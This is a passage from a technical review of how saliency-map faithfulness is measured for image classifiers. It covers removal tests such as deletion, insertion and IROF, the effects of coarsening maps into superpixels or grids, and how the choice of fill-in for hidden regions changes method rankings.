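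The number of bins matters for real maps too. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 5 to 20 on ImageNet, the coefficient of the leading method, Transformer-MM, fell from 0.604 to 0.365. ATTCAT's coefficient rose from 0.318 to 0.362, moving that method from sixth place to second. These networks divide a photograph into 196 patches, so even the smallest bins hold the equivalent of about ten patches, and the results don't show how well the maps rank single patches.

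SaCo separates random maps from real ones better than the older, cumulative tests in the same study. Random maps scored close to 0 on SaCo across all three datasets, but scored about as well as established methods on several of the older tests. SaCo's scores for individual images correlated only weakly with those of the older tests, at 0.18 to 0.22. The older tests had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another, which is partly expected because they all remove pixels cumulatively.

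### Removing whole segments

Rieger and Hansen (2020) addressed a related problem with pixel removal in *IROF*. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so removing one may not affect the classifier even if the feature it belongs to is essential. Their test, *Iterative Removal of Features*, divides the image into superpixels with SLIC and gives each segment the mean score of its pixels. It then removes the segments from highest mean to lowest, dividing the class score at each step by its original value. The result is the area above the curve of these normalised scores, and higher is better.

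IROF therefore coarsens every map before scoring it. If no scores are negative, a pixel map and its average over IROF's segments get the same result, so the test cannot detect the detail lost in that averaging. It can detect a loss from averaging over other regions, such as a 7×7 grid whose cells straddle several segments. Gevaert and colleagues, who used about 100 segments per image, note that a method that finds a few highly disruptive pixels may do well on deletion and poorly on IROF, while one that finds the right regions may do the opposite.

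Negative scores can distort the removal order because the published formula takes absolute values before averaging the pixel scores in each segment. A segment whose pixels have opposing effects can therefore be removed early, even though hiding it doesn't change the classifier's output.

Ranking segments by their mean score also corrects for area. Ranking by total score would favour large segments, so a wide stretch of sky could come first even if none of its pixels mattered much. But the curve has one step per segment, regardless of size. Suppose hiding a segment of 100 pixels lowers the score from 10 to 4, hiding a segment of 10 pixels lowers it from 10 to 6, and hiding both lowers it to 0. A correct map gives the segments totals of 6 and 4, and means of 0.06 and 0.4. IROF removes the small segment first, which gives an average score of 3 over the two steps. Removing the large one first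 would give a better average of 2, so the correction gives this correct map a worse result. Segments should be ranked by mean score if the curve is plotted against the number of pixels removed, and by total score if it is plotted against the number of segments removed.

The same problem affects *Seg-Sensitivity-n*, a version of sensitivity-n that Gevaert and colleagues introduced for large images. It removes random sets of segments instead of pixels, because 100 random sets sample the combinations of 100 segments better than those of 50,176 pixels. Its published formula adds up the segments' mean scores. When the two segments above are removed one at a time, the predicted drops are 0.06 and 0.4 and the actual drops are 6 and 4, so the correlation is −1 even though the map is correct. Adding up the segments' total scores instead would make it 1.

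Rieger and Hansen tested whether IROF was more sensitive than earlier tests by comparing a gradient map with random choices on 40 images. IROF separated the two far more clearly (p = 0.000004) than removing single pixels (p = 0.04) or squares (p = 0.009) when segments and pixels were filled with the dataset's mean colour. When segments were filled with black, IROF's p-value was 0.12. They state that all the p-values were below 0.05, but their table contradicts this for both tests that used black.

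Scoring clearly above random choices doesn't prove that a map reflects the network, as the skin disease experiment shows. Random segments scored 19.2, LIME 23.2, the gradient map 25.7 and Integrated Gradients 29.2. A Sobel filter, which finds edges in the photograph and never uses the network, scored 30.3. Only Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad did better, at 33.0 to 35.3. The filter may have scored well because it picked out the edges of the lesions, which the network probably used as well.

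Researchers still use both IROF and the broader idea of removing segments. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) includes IROF among its evaluation measures, and Blücher and colleagues treat superpixels as the basic features of an image. They found that the number of superpixels has about twice as much effect as their shape on how quickly the classifier's output falls under random removal. Two studies that use different numbers of superpixels therefore have different random-removal baselines.

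### Curves plotted against information

Kapishnikov and colleagues developed a form of insertion to evaluate XRAI. They started from a blurred image, restored the highest-ranked pixels and ran the classifier. They estimated the image's information content from its compressed file size rather than from the number of restored pixels. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes the two resulting *performance information curves*. One plots the classifier's accuracy at each level of information. The other plots the median of the original label's probability, as a share of its value for the intact image.

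Measuring restored information by compressed file size can favor coarse maps. Sharp pixels scattered across a smooth blur compress poorly, so restoring 1,000 of them usually adds more to the file than restoring a solid block of 1,000. A coarse map can therefore restore more of the picture for the same number of bytes. This is reasonable if the aim is a compact description of what the classifier needs, but it isn't a neutral way to compare coarse and fine maps.

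XRAI scored highest on these curves, with areas between 0.720 and 0.749, and Grad-CAM followed closely. Kapishnikov and colleagues argued that the rankings supported the measure because they matched general opinion and what the researchers could see in the maps. That agreement is evidence about plausibility, and the measure may share people's preference for clean, connected regions. The 2026 studies by Danese, Schinagl, Trędowicz and their colleagues use deletion and insertion instead.

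### Very large images

Linear steps fail when the evidence occupies a tiny part of the image. In an image 8,192 pixels wide and high, a 1 per cent step removes about 671,000 pixels. A 16×16 target has only 256, so the first step removes it whether the map ranks it first or just somewhere in the top 1 per cent.

Danese and colleagues therefore introduced a log-scale version of deletion for images of up to several thousand pixels a side. It removes fractions of the image from $2^{-18}$ to 1, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and measures the area under the score curve on that scale. For the 8,192-pixel image, the smallest fraction is 256 pixels. Suppose the score falls from 1 to 0 when the target disappears. If the map ranks the target first, the area is close to 0. If the target disappears only after 1/128 of the image has been removed, the score stays at 1 for 11 of the 18 doublings and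 the area is about 0.61. On a linear scale, this area would be only 0.008.

However, ties matter much more on the logarithmic scale. If a map divides the same image into a 16×16 grid, its top cell is 1/256 of the picture, and 10 of the 18 doublings fall inside that cell. More than half of the scale therefore depends on an order within the cell that the map doesn't provide.

Danese and colleagues deal with ties explicitly in another test, the *pointing game*, which counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies on the target. They pick one of the tied pixels at random, so a map with the same score everywhere has an expected result equal to the target's share of the image, about four in a million for the 16×16 target. If any tied pixel could count, that map would always get a perfect 1.000. They also dropped the original game's 15-pixel margin for near misses, because a coarse map's maximum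 can overlap that margin even when the map hasn't located the target.

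## What happens to measured faithfulness as maps are coarsened

A fair test of coarseness keeps the classifier and the attribution method fixed and changes only the regions. Gong and colleagues ran such a test on 200 ImageNet photographs with four gradient-based methods. They averaged each method's pixel map over superpixels, square patches, and random groups of pixels, with the same number of groups each time.

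### Superpixels, squares and random groups

The table shows results, in per cent, for the simple gradient and Integrated Gradients. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion and μFidelity.

| Scores averaged over | Gradient: deletion | Gradient: insertion | Gradient: μFidelity | Int. Gradients: deletion | Int. Gradients: insertion | Int. Gradients: μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
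| Nothing (pixel map) | 14.0 | 54.2 | 27.9 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 30.8 |
| Superpixels | 13.8 | 62.9 | 27.2 | 13.4 | 64.4 | 31.7 |
| Squares | 21.4 | 58.0 | 26.8 | 18.5 | 61.8 | 30.4 |
| Random groups | 23.0 | 42.9 | 24.1 | 21.2 | 49.3 | 4.6 |

For the simple gradient, superpixels left deletion almost unchanged, raised insertion by 8.7 points and lowered μFidelity slightly.

The random groups control for the effects of averaging over groups of the same size. If a 224×224 image has 1,000 groups, each group's value is a mean over about 50 pixels, whether those pixels form a superpixel or are scattered across the image. Both kinds of averaging reduce independent noise by the same factor and leave the map with at most 1,000 different values. Random groups made all three faithfulness scores worse, so these effects don't explain the superpixels' results, and it matters which pixels are averaged together.

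Squares group neighbouring pixels without following the content of the image, so comparing them with random groups and superpixels helps separate the effect of grouping neighbours from the effect of fitting regions to the image. On insertion, squares beat random groups by 15.1 points for the simple gradient, and superpixels beat squares by another 4.9. On deletion, squares beat random groups by only 1.6 points, and superpixels beat squares by 7.6. Grouping neighbours therefore accounts for most of the difference on insertion, while a good deletion score seems to need regions that fit the image. Superpixels beat squares on every measure for all four methods.

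The sizes of the superpixels may be part of the reason, along with their edges. An algorithm such as Quickshift tends to make small superpixels where a photograph is detailed and large ones where it is plain. Averaging the map over superpixels from a different photograph would show how much their fit to the image matters, because those regions would have a similar mix of sizes but in the wrong places.

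A random score for each superpixel would be another useful control. Squares also raised the insertion score from 54.2 to 58.0, so part of the superpixels' 62.9 may come from insertion's bias towards solid blocks. Superpixels matched the gradient's pixel map on deletion, even though deletion is biased towards scattered pixels. This result is better evidence that averaging kept what mattered to the classifier than the larger gain on insertion is.

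Integrated Gradients is the exception. Superpixels worsened its deletion score from 11.3 to 13.4, although they improved insertion. Its pixel map may contain more real detail that averaging removes, but SmoothGrad started from a similar deletion score of 11.1 and did not worsen. The μFidelity of 4.6 for Integrated Gradients with random groups may be a misprint, since the other three methods score between 24.1 and 31.3 there.

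Small differences mean little with 200 images. If the change in a score has a standard deviation of 10 points from image to image, its average over 200 images has a standard error of 0.7. A change of 0.2 would be noise, a change of 2.1 would probably be real, and a change of 8.7 would be hard to doubt. All four methods also start from input gradients, and the maps are coarsened only by averaging, so the experiment can't establish what happens with Grad-CAM, or with LIME, which hides regions.

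### How large the regions can be

Gong and colleagues also varied the size of the superpixels and plotted μFidelity against stability, measured as the SSIM between the maps of two separately trained networks. Small superpixels greatly improved stability and slightly reduced μFidelity, though sometimes both improved. Very large superpixels made both worse. Gong and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 2,000 groups for this experiment.

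A map with the recommended 1,000 to 2,000 groups is still fine-grained. On a 224×224 image, each group has 25 to 50 pixels, about the area of a square 5 to 7 pixels wide. By comparison, a 7×7 Grad-CAM map has only 49 cells, and LIME often uses a few dozen superpixels. The recommendation therefore does not support maps that score whole objects or large object parts.

SSIM may also overstate the gain in stability, because both networks' maps have the same superpixel edges, which raises SSIM even where the scores differ. Coarseness alone can't explain the gain, though, because SSIM fell again for the largest regions.

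*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, a 2025 paper on diagnosing machine faults, shows more directly how large regions fail. It computed Shapley values for patches of simulated signals in which some components were relevant to the fault and others were not. The scores separated the two kinds when the patches were small or medium, but with the largest patches, a relevant component and an irrelevant one became indistinguishable. The data were signals instead of photographs, but the same limit applies to images, because a single score for a region can't distinguish between the things inside it.

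Enlarging the patches that a test removes is a different experiment from coarsening the map. In their work on spectral properties, Mehrpanah and colleagues tested deletion with patches of 1×1 to 7×7 pixels around the selected pixels. For a gradient map, the removed area grew from 1 per cent of the image to 5, 8 and 11 per cent, because the selected pixels were scattered and each patch also removed their neighbours. Larger patches add area to a compact highlight only at its edge, so they remove more of the image for a speckled map than for a smooth one. Comparing the two maps is therefore unfair unless the total removed area is kept the same.

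### Filtering and blurring gradient maps

A map can also lose fine detail without being divided into regions. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) applied a low-pass filter to the gradient before each method used it to build a map. For each network and method, they chose the cut-off that maximised the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,280 ImageNet images, then tested it on 1,280 others.

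On a ResNet-50, this difference rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for the simple gradient, from 0.24 to 0.31 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy gradients, already scored 0.36 and hardly changed. Filtering the gradient first worked better than filtering the finished map. The best cut-off could be very low. In one example it was 10, on a scale where 224 means no filtering, and at 5 the map became too diffuse to read.

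Muzellec and colleagues regard the lost detail as an artefact. They traced much of it to max-pooling, a step that shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The gradient flows only to the positions of those values, which creates a checkerboard pattern. An untrained network showed a similar pattern. They also tested how well gradients predict the change in the classifier's output under a perturbation. The filtered gradient predicted it almost as well as the original did, and better than shuffled or random gradients.

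This is good evidence that the fine detail reveals little about what the network learned, but it doesn't make the detail false. In a max-pooling window, a tiny change to a value below the maximum has no effect, and the unfiltered gradient correctly reflects that.

μFidelity, in contrast, changed by no more than 0.02 for any of the filtered methods. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the measure, because they found that random maps scored higher when they were grainier. If the same bias affects Gong and colleagues' experiment, their curve overstates the cost of superpixels. It may not affect every version of μFidelity, however, since random pixel scores did badly in Danese and colleagues' version.

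In an older experiment, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) blurred finished maps far more heavily. It joined four photographs into a 2×2 grid and measured the share of a map's positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the right class. An even spread would give 25 per cent. Pixel maps from Integrated Gradients did poorly at first, but they outperformed Grad-CAM on VGG11, a convolutional network, after being blurred with a kernel 257 pixels wide on a grid 448 pixels wide.

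The measure ignores negative attributions, which helps to explain the gain. Suppose two pixels in the correct photograph have attributions of 3 and −1, and two pixels in another photograph have 2 and −2. The correct photograph has 3 of the 5 units of positive attribution, or 60 per cent. Averaging within each photograph gives both pixels 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so the correct photograph's share rises to 100 per cent. Blurring has much the same effect because nearby positive and negative attributions can cancel before the test counts the positive ones.

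The cancellation helps only if the signs are informative. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, improved with blurring on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18 or a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation re-centres the values inside a network around zero, and Rao and colleagues suggest that this makes the signs of individual contributions almost random and moves the information about direction into constants that the map leaves out.

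They also checked whether the blurred maps succeeded and failed on the same images as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores. The blur's standard deviation is a quarter of the kernel width.

| Kernel width in pixels | None | 9 | 33 | 65 | 129 | 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
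| Integrated Gradients, ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Input×Gradient, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Input×Gradient, ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Judging by the figures, much of the difference between a noisy gradient map and a Grad-CAM map seems to be one of scale, though agreeing with Grad-CAM doesn't make a map faithful.

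In a second test, blurring made gradient-based maps slightly worse. Rao and colleagues changed the network so that each photograph in the grid had its own classification output and could not affect the outputs for the others. Any attribution outside the right photograph was therefore certainly wrong. The maps were almost perfect before blurring, but the blur carried attribution across the borders between photographs. An extended version of the study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), showed that blurring localised better than SmoothGrad in the ordinary grid test, except for Input×Gradient on ResNet-18.

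### Scoring regions by hiding them

For methods that hide regions of an image, the shape of the regions can matter more than the formula that turns the classifier's responses into scores. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet images and three convolutional networks. They divided each image into either a 7×7 grid or about 49 SLIC superpixels, and measured the symmetric relevance gain, which is the area between the two deletion curves. With one score per region, replacing the grid with superpixels raised LIME's average gain from 15.0 to 17.4 per cent. Four scoring formulas, including those of LIME and SHAP, differed by only 1.2 points on the same grid.

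They also tested a way of making region scores vary from pixel to pixel. It comes from RISE, a 2018 method that hides random sets of grid cells behind masks with soft edges. A pixel's score is a weighted average of the region scores,

$$w_p = \frac{\sum_s w_s M_s^p}{\sum_s M_s^p},$$

where $w_s$ is the score of region $s$ and $M_s^p$ is how strongly hiding that region fades pixel $p$. A pixel on the border between regions that score 4 and 2, and that fade it equally, gets 3.

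These pixel scores improved the result for every combination of regions and formula. LIME's average rose from 15.0 to 16.8 on the grid and from 17.4 to 18.2 with superpixels. The classifier does not run again for this step, so the extra detail is interpolation. It can still be correct because an important object often extends past the border of a grid cell. *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024), an earlier version of the study, suggests that superpixels gain less because their borders are already better. It also warns that pixel scores may have an advantage in the calculation that people would not notice.

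The number of masks had a larger effect than either change. With random masks, LIME's average gain was 6.8 per cent for 50 masks, 24.1 for 400 and 25.8 for several thousand. Fifty masks are barely enough to estimate 49 region scores. Finer regions need more masks, so an experiment that increases the number of regions without adding masks measures sampling error as well as coarseness.

The choice between colour-based algorithms seems to matter less, at least in some uses. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) trains a classifier to select a few superpixels and predict the label from them alone. Replacing SLIC with Watershed, at a similar number of superpixels, lowered its accuracy on a nine-class version of ImageNet from 94.4 to 94.0 per cent. Gong and colleagues also saw little difference between gradient maps made with different superpixel algorithms.

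*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) gave LIME segments from SAM, a large model pretrained to outline objects in photographs. The paper compared these with segments from four older algorithms, adjusted to produce a similar number of segments, about 21 per image on average. The test used 100 images and EfficientNet-B4, and each explanation highlighted up to three segments.

Hiding the highlighted segments changed the label in 72 images with SAM, compared with 33 to 44 for the older algorithms. Keeping only those segments preserved the label in 77 images, compared with 68 to 79. SAM therefore did much better than the older algorithms in the first test, but no better than Watershed in the second. This makes sense if SAM outlines the whole object, because hiding the object leaves the classifier nothing to recognise, while a few pieces of it may be enough to preserve the label.

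Part of SAM's advantage may come from how much of the image its explanations cover, since hiding a larger area usually does more damage to the prediction. Knab and colleagues measured coverage of 0.17 for SAM and 0.12 to 0.15 for the others. When they removed segments one by one, SAM did worse than SLIC with ordinary LIME (1.12 against 0.81; lower is better) but better with three variants of LIME (0.44 to 0.50). SAM's advantage was also less clear on ResNet-101.

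### When colour is a poor guide to regions

Superpixels suit photographs because a change in colour often marks the edge of an object. On a scanned page, most colour changes are the edges of letters. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned pages into classes such as invoices and budgets. They ran LIME with superpixels, with plain grids, and with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the text. Some versions added grid cells for the background between the boxes.

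The third column of numbers below is the insertion score minus the deletion score. The last column is the rank correlation between the region scores from repeated runs.

| Regions | Insertion | Deletion | Difference | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 | 0.432 |
| SLIC | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 | 0.792 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 | 0.975 |
| Text boxes only | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 | 0.933 |
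| Boxes and one background region | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 | 0.875 |
| Boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 | 0.843 |
| Boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 | 0.763 |
| Boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 | 0.615 |

With Quickshift, the classifier's confidence was low in both the deletion and insertion tests, whichever regions were visible, so the order of the regions made almost no difference. Quickshift's low deletion score is therefore weak evidence that its map is faithful.

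In the last three rows, the boxes are kept and only the coarseness varies. Finer background cells lowered insertion and the agreement between repeated runs, while deletion improved at first and then levelled off. As with the photographs, insertion favoured coarser regions more than deletion did. Telnoff and colleagues found that explanations with more regions needed more masks to stabilise, so sampling error probably accounts for some of the decline.

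The success of the text boxes is harder to interpret. When the boxes are the only regions, the masks presumably leave the background visible because it belongs to no region. Adding one region for the background turned the best result into the worst, although the boxes stayed the same. The scores evidently depend on how much of the page the masks can hide, as well as on whether LIME ranks the text correctly.

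The rows also differ in their number of regions. SLIC produced more than 70 regions on at least one page, compared with 16 in the plain grid. The version with boxes and a 10×10 grid, which also has many regions, scored about the same as SLIC on every measure in the table. Fewer regions may therefore explain part of the plain grid's lead over SLIC. On photographs, where Pihlgren and Främling kept the number of regions about equal, SLIC beat the grid.

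The clearest failure of superpixels involved identification codes. Many pages in this dataset carry a printed code that reveals their class, and earlier studies found that networks rely on these codes and lose accuracy when the codes are covered. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and the text boxes gave the code the highest score on 15 of them. SLIC superpixels ranked the code among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. An auditor reading the SLIC maps would probably have missed the shortcut on those 10 pages.

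Telnoff and colleagues blame superpixels that merge the code with the background, diluting its importance. Averaging pixel scores would cause that dilution, but LIME hides the whole superpixel, so a superpixel that contains the entire code should score about as highly as a box around it. A more likely cause is that the code is split across several superpixels. When the classifier needs all four of a set of superpixels, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula gives each only an eighth of the credit. The comparison also starts from pages where the boxes succeeded, so it can't show how often SLIC finds a code that the boxes miss.

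In *LIMEcraft*, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) describe similar problems with zebra stripes, partly hidden objects and medical images, where automatic superpixels can split one object or merge several. Their tool lets a person outline the important objects first, and it divides the inside and outside separately. This prevents the merging, but the map can then be used only to answer questions about regions the person thought to draw.

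### Patch size in vision transformers

A vision transformer first divides an image into patches. Its attention maps show how much weight the network gives to each patch, so the patch size limits how fine the maps can be. Changing the patch size means training a different classifier, so it is not an ideal way to vary coarseness.

*Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) tried patches from 2 to 28 pixels wide on medical images. In its examples, the network with the smallest patches had focused attention maps and predicted correctly, while the one with the largest patches had nearly uniform maps and predicted incorrectly. The paper compared these maps by eye. A uniform map may faithfully describe a network that found nothing useful.

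In *A Spitting Image*, Aasan, Kolbjørnsen and colleagues (2024) varied the shape of the patches instead. They trained transformers on squares, superpixels and random irregular cells, then measured how far the classifier's score fell when they removed the parts a map highlighted. Attention-based maps beat LIME on this test for the superpixel network, but not for the other two. The random cells act as a control, like Gong and colleagues' random groups, and show that irregular shapes alone don't give attention-based maps this advantage. But each network learned from a different kind of patch, so the superpixel network may simply behave in a way that attention describes better.

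Comparisons between different kinds of network are even harder to interpret. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that attention maps from a small transformer had less than half the deletion score of Grad-CAM maps from either of two convolutional networks. The paper acknowledges that the transformer's maps differed both in spatial detail and in how directly they reflected the network's output, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to coarseness.

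### Comparing the changes

The table below lists results from experiments that kept the classifier fixed. Each change is from the finer map to the coarser one, except in the rows for Pihlgren and Främling and for Knab and colleagues, where the number of regions stays about the same.

| What changed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, pixels to superpixels (Gong and colleagues) | Insertion | 54.2 to 62.9, better |
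| | Deletion | 14.0 to 13.8, about the same |
| | μFidelity | 27.9 to 27.2, slightly worse |
| Integrated Gradients, pixels to superpixels (Gong and colleagues) | Deletion | 11.3 to 13.4, worse |
| Gradient, pixels to squares (Gong and colleagues) | Deletion | 14.0 to 21.4, much worse |
| SmoothGrad, low-pass filter (Muzellec and colleagues) | Insertion minus deletion | 0.23 to 0.37, better |
| | μFidelity | 0.45 to 0.44, about the same |
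| Integrated Gradients, blurred (Rao and colleagues) | Share on the right photograph | Better |
| | Same, with photographs unable to affect each other | Slightly worse |
| LIME, grid to superpixels (Pihlgren and Främling) | Symmetric relevance gain | 15.0 to 17.4, better |
| LIME, SLIC to SAM segments (Knab and colleagues) | Labels changed by hiding the highlight | 39 to 72, better |
| LIME on documents, boxes with 30×10 grid to 4×4 grid (Telnoff and colleagues) | Insertion | 0.266 to 0.522, better |
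| | Deletion | 0.090 to 0.133, worse |

In the studies that report insertion and deletion separately, coarser maps clearly improve only on insertion, which favours solid blocks. Deletion scores stay level at best, and get much worse when the regions don't fit the image. A coarse map that improves on insertion and does no worse on deletion can reasonably be considered as faithful as the pixel map it came from. Superpixels of 25 to 50 pixels nearly meet that standard for the simple gradient, but none of these experiments shows that regions the size of a dog's head do.

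## How the way of removing a region changes the verdict

Every removal test has to replace the regions it hides with something, and the replacement can itself change the classifier's output. Suppose a black square over the grass lowers the score for "dog" from 0.9 to 0.3. The classifier may have relied on the grass. But the square may also have made the photograph so unlike the training images that the score would have fallen wherever the square was placed. The test measures both effects together, and only the first is relevant to whether the saliency map is faithful.

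This problem is worse for regions than for single pixels. A missing pixel's value can be nearly determined from its neighbours, but the middle of a dog-sized hole is hard to infer from the pixels around its edges. Superpixels also tend to follow the contours of objects, so filling a dog's region with flat grey still leaves its outline. Methods such as LIME hide regions to compute their scores, so a bad fill-in can distort the map as well as the test.

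### Five ways to fill a hole

Blücher and colleagues compared five fill-ins on ImageNet photographs:

| Fill-in | What replaces a hidden region |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average colour of the dataset |
| Histogram | One colour drawn from the photograph itself |
| Training set | Pixels from a random training photograph |
| cv2 | Values worked out from the surrounding pixels |
| Diffusion | New content from a generative image model |

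Each photograph was divided into 10 to 500 squares, SLIC superpixels or SAM segments. The three networks were a standard ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained with a newer procedure, and a vision transformer.

Their measure of how much a fill-in disrupts a network is the *reference-out-of-model-scope score*, or R-OMS. It doesn't involve a saliency map. It hides the regions in a random order $\pi$, records the probability of the network's original label after each step, and averages the area under the resulting curve over many orders:

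$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n} p_{\hat c}\big(x_{\pi,s}\big)\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of regions, $x_{\pi,s}$ is the image after the first $s$ regions in the order are removed, and $p_{\hat c}$ is the probability of the label the network gave the intact image. A high score means the network still recognises the original class from what remains. The next table shows how much R-OMS varied with each choice, measured by the interquartile range.

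| Choice | Variation in R-OMS |
|---|---|
| Fill-in | 0.188 |
| Number of regions | 0.074 |
| Network | 0.055 |
| Shape of regions | 0.037 |

The fill-in matters about five times as much as the shape of the regions. Diffusion scored highest throughout. Pixels from other training photographs scored poorly because, although each patch was natural, it didn't match the rest of the picture.

People can't judge these effects by eye. The two ResNet-50s have the same design, but the one with the newer training stayed confident when flat patches covered much of the image. Blücher and colleagues attribute this to its elaborate data augmentation, in which random changes to the training images taught it to ignore uninformative patches.

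The effect of hole size also depends on the fill-in method. For the same total hidden area, the mean, histogram and training-set fill-ins disrupted the network less when the regions were few and large. Only cv2 and diffusion, which infer what belongs in the hole, disrupted it less when the regions were many and small.

A high R-OMS isn't always a good sign, though. A fill-in that painted the original dog back into the hole would get an excellent score, but a removal test using it would measure nothing. The best evidence that diffusion doesn't simply do this comes from the vision transformer, which can run with some patches left out. Its R-OMS and internal features were similar whether Blücher and colleagues left the patches out or filled them by diffusion.

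### How the two removal orders disagree

The choice of fill-in can change which saliency method ranks first, as the earlier results for Integrated Gradients showed. Blücher and colleagues tested 40 set-ups, combining the five fill-ins with four region counts, from 25 to 5,000, and the two ResNet-50s. For each set-up, they averaged several methods' pixel scores within superpixels and ranked the methods on 100 photographs. Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. In the set-ups with the lowest R-OMS, a random map beat established methods in both removal orders.

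Much of the disagreement arises because the fill-in limits how well any map can score. Suppose a random order gives an area of 0.2. Removing the most important regions first can lower the area by at most 0.2, while removing the least important first can raise it by up to 0.8. If a gentler fill-in gives the random order an area of 0.7, these limits become 0.7 and 0.3. Each order can separate good maps from bad ones only when its limit is large enough. In the experiments, the gap between methods grew with R-OMS when the most important regions were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank with it when the least important were removed first (−0.92).

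The symmetric relevance gain, the area between the two deletion curves, is the sum of these two gains, so the random result cancels out:

$$\text{SRG} = (\text{R-OMS} - \text{MIF}) + (\text{LIF} - \text{R-OMS}) = \text{LIF} - \text{MIF}.$$

MIF is the area when the most influential regions are removed first, and LIF is the area when the least influential are removed first. A low MIF and a high LIF are good. One equation in the study reverses these directions, but its diagram of the two curves and its formula for the gain are correct. In the made-up example below, the same map gets the same gain with a harsh fill-in and a gentle one, but the two removal orders give opposite impressions of where the map succeeds.

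| Fill-in | Random order | MIF | LIF | Gain from MIF | Gain from LIF | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Gentle | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The gain can also be read as a comparison between a map and its inverse. Removing the least important regions first is the same as reversing the map's ranking and removing the most important first, so a map that does no better than its inverse has a gain of 0.

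With this measure, the 40 set-ups produced only seven rankings, which differed in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. For layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network, the variance across set-ups was 0.0005 with this measure, compared with 0.0110 for MIF and 0.0128 for LIF.

Agreement between set-ups doesn't prove that the ranking is correct. The gain cancels a fill-in's average effect, but not an effect that differs from region to region. Black paint barely changes a black dog, for example, so a map that correctly ranks the dog first would look wrong in both orders.

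### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how networks respond to blacked-out regions. They blacked out 16×16 patches of ImageNet photographs for a ResNet-50, but left the patches out of the input for a small vision transformer.

When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each image at random, the ResNet's labels shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with only a quarter of the image blacked out, the ResNet's new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The transformer's labels stayed varied, and when they changed, the new label was usually related to the old one. The researchers call the ResNet's error *missingness bias*. The transformer showed much less of this bias even when they blacked out its patches instead of leaving them out, so part of the difference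 comes from the network and part from leaving patches out.

The bias can make a removal test useless. For a ResNet and a transformer, Jain and colleagues hid the regions ranked highest by four LIME maps: the network's own, one from a network of the same design with a different random start, one from the other type of network, and a random map. The ResNet changed its labels at about the same rate for all four. The transformer changed its labels most often with its own map, second most often with the map from the other transformer, and only slightly more often with the ResNet's map than with the random one. If a coarse map does no better than a random one on a ResNet, the test may therefore be at fault.

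LIME's maps were themselves unreliable on the ResNet. Jain and colleagues computed them with eight fill colours and compared the top regions for each pair of colours. These regions overlapped hardly more than randomly selected ones would have.

The bias was weaker for very large patches, up to 56×56 pixels, which fits Blücher and colleagues' result for simple fill-ins. This may be because scattered small black squares look rather like a crossword. Blurring the hidden regions also reduced the bias, but it left some information behind, since people could still roughly make out what some fully blurred photographs showed. Switching from squares to SLIC superpixels did not help much.

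### Outlines that survive removal

With superpixels, the shape of the removed region is a separate problem. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) used several methods to pick the most important region in each of 500 ImageNet photographs, then hid that region. When LIME or another superpixel method picked the region, the class score fell less than when they hid a random region of the same size. When they kept only the picked region and hid everything else, the superpixel methods did much better than random.

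Kenny and colleagues think the superpixels did badly in the first test because an object's shape remains visible after its superpixel is removed. The second test supports this, since the same superpixels clearly contained useful evidence. But the random regions had smoother shapes that cut across objects. Randomly chosen superpixels would have been a better control, because removing them would also have left outlines.

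Blücher and colleagues also found that SAM segments, which follow objects closely, gave higher R-OMS scores than squares for the three simple fill-ins but lower scores for cv2 and diffusion. With the simple fill-ins, the segments' outlines probably helped the network recognise the original class.

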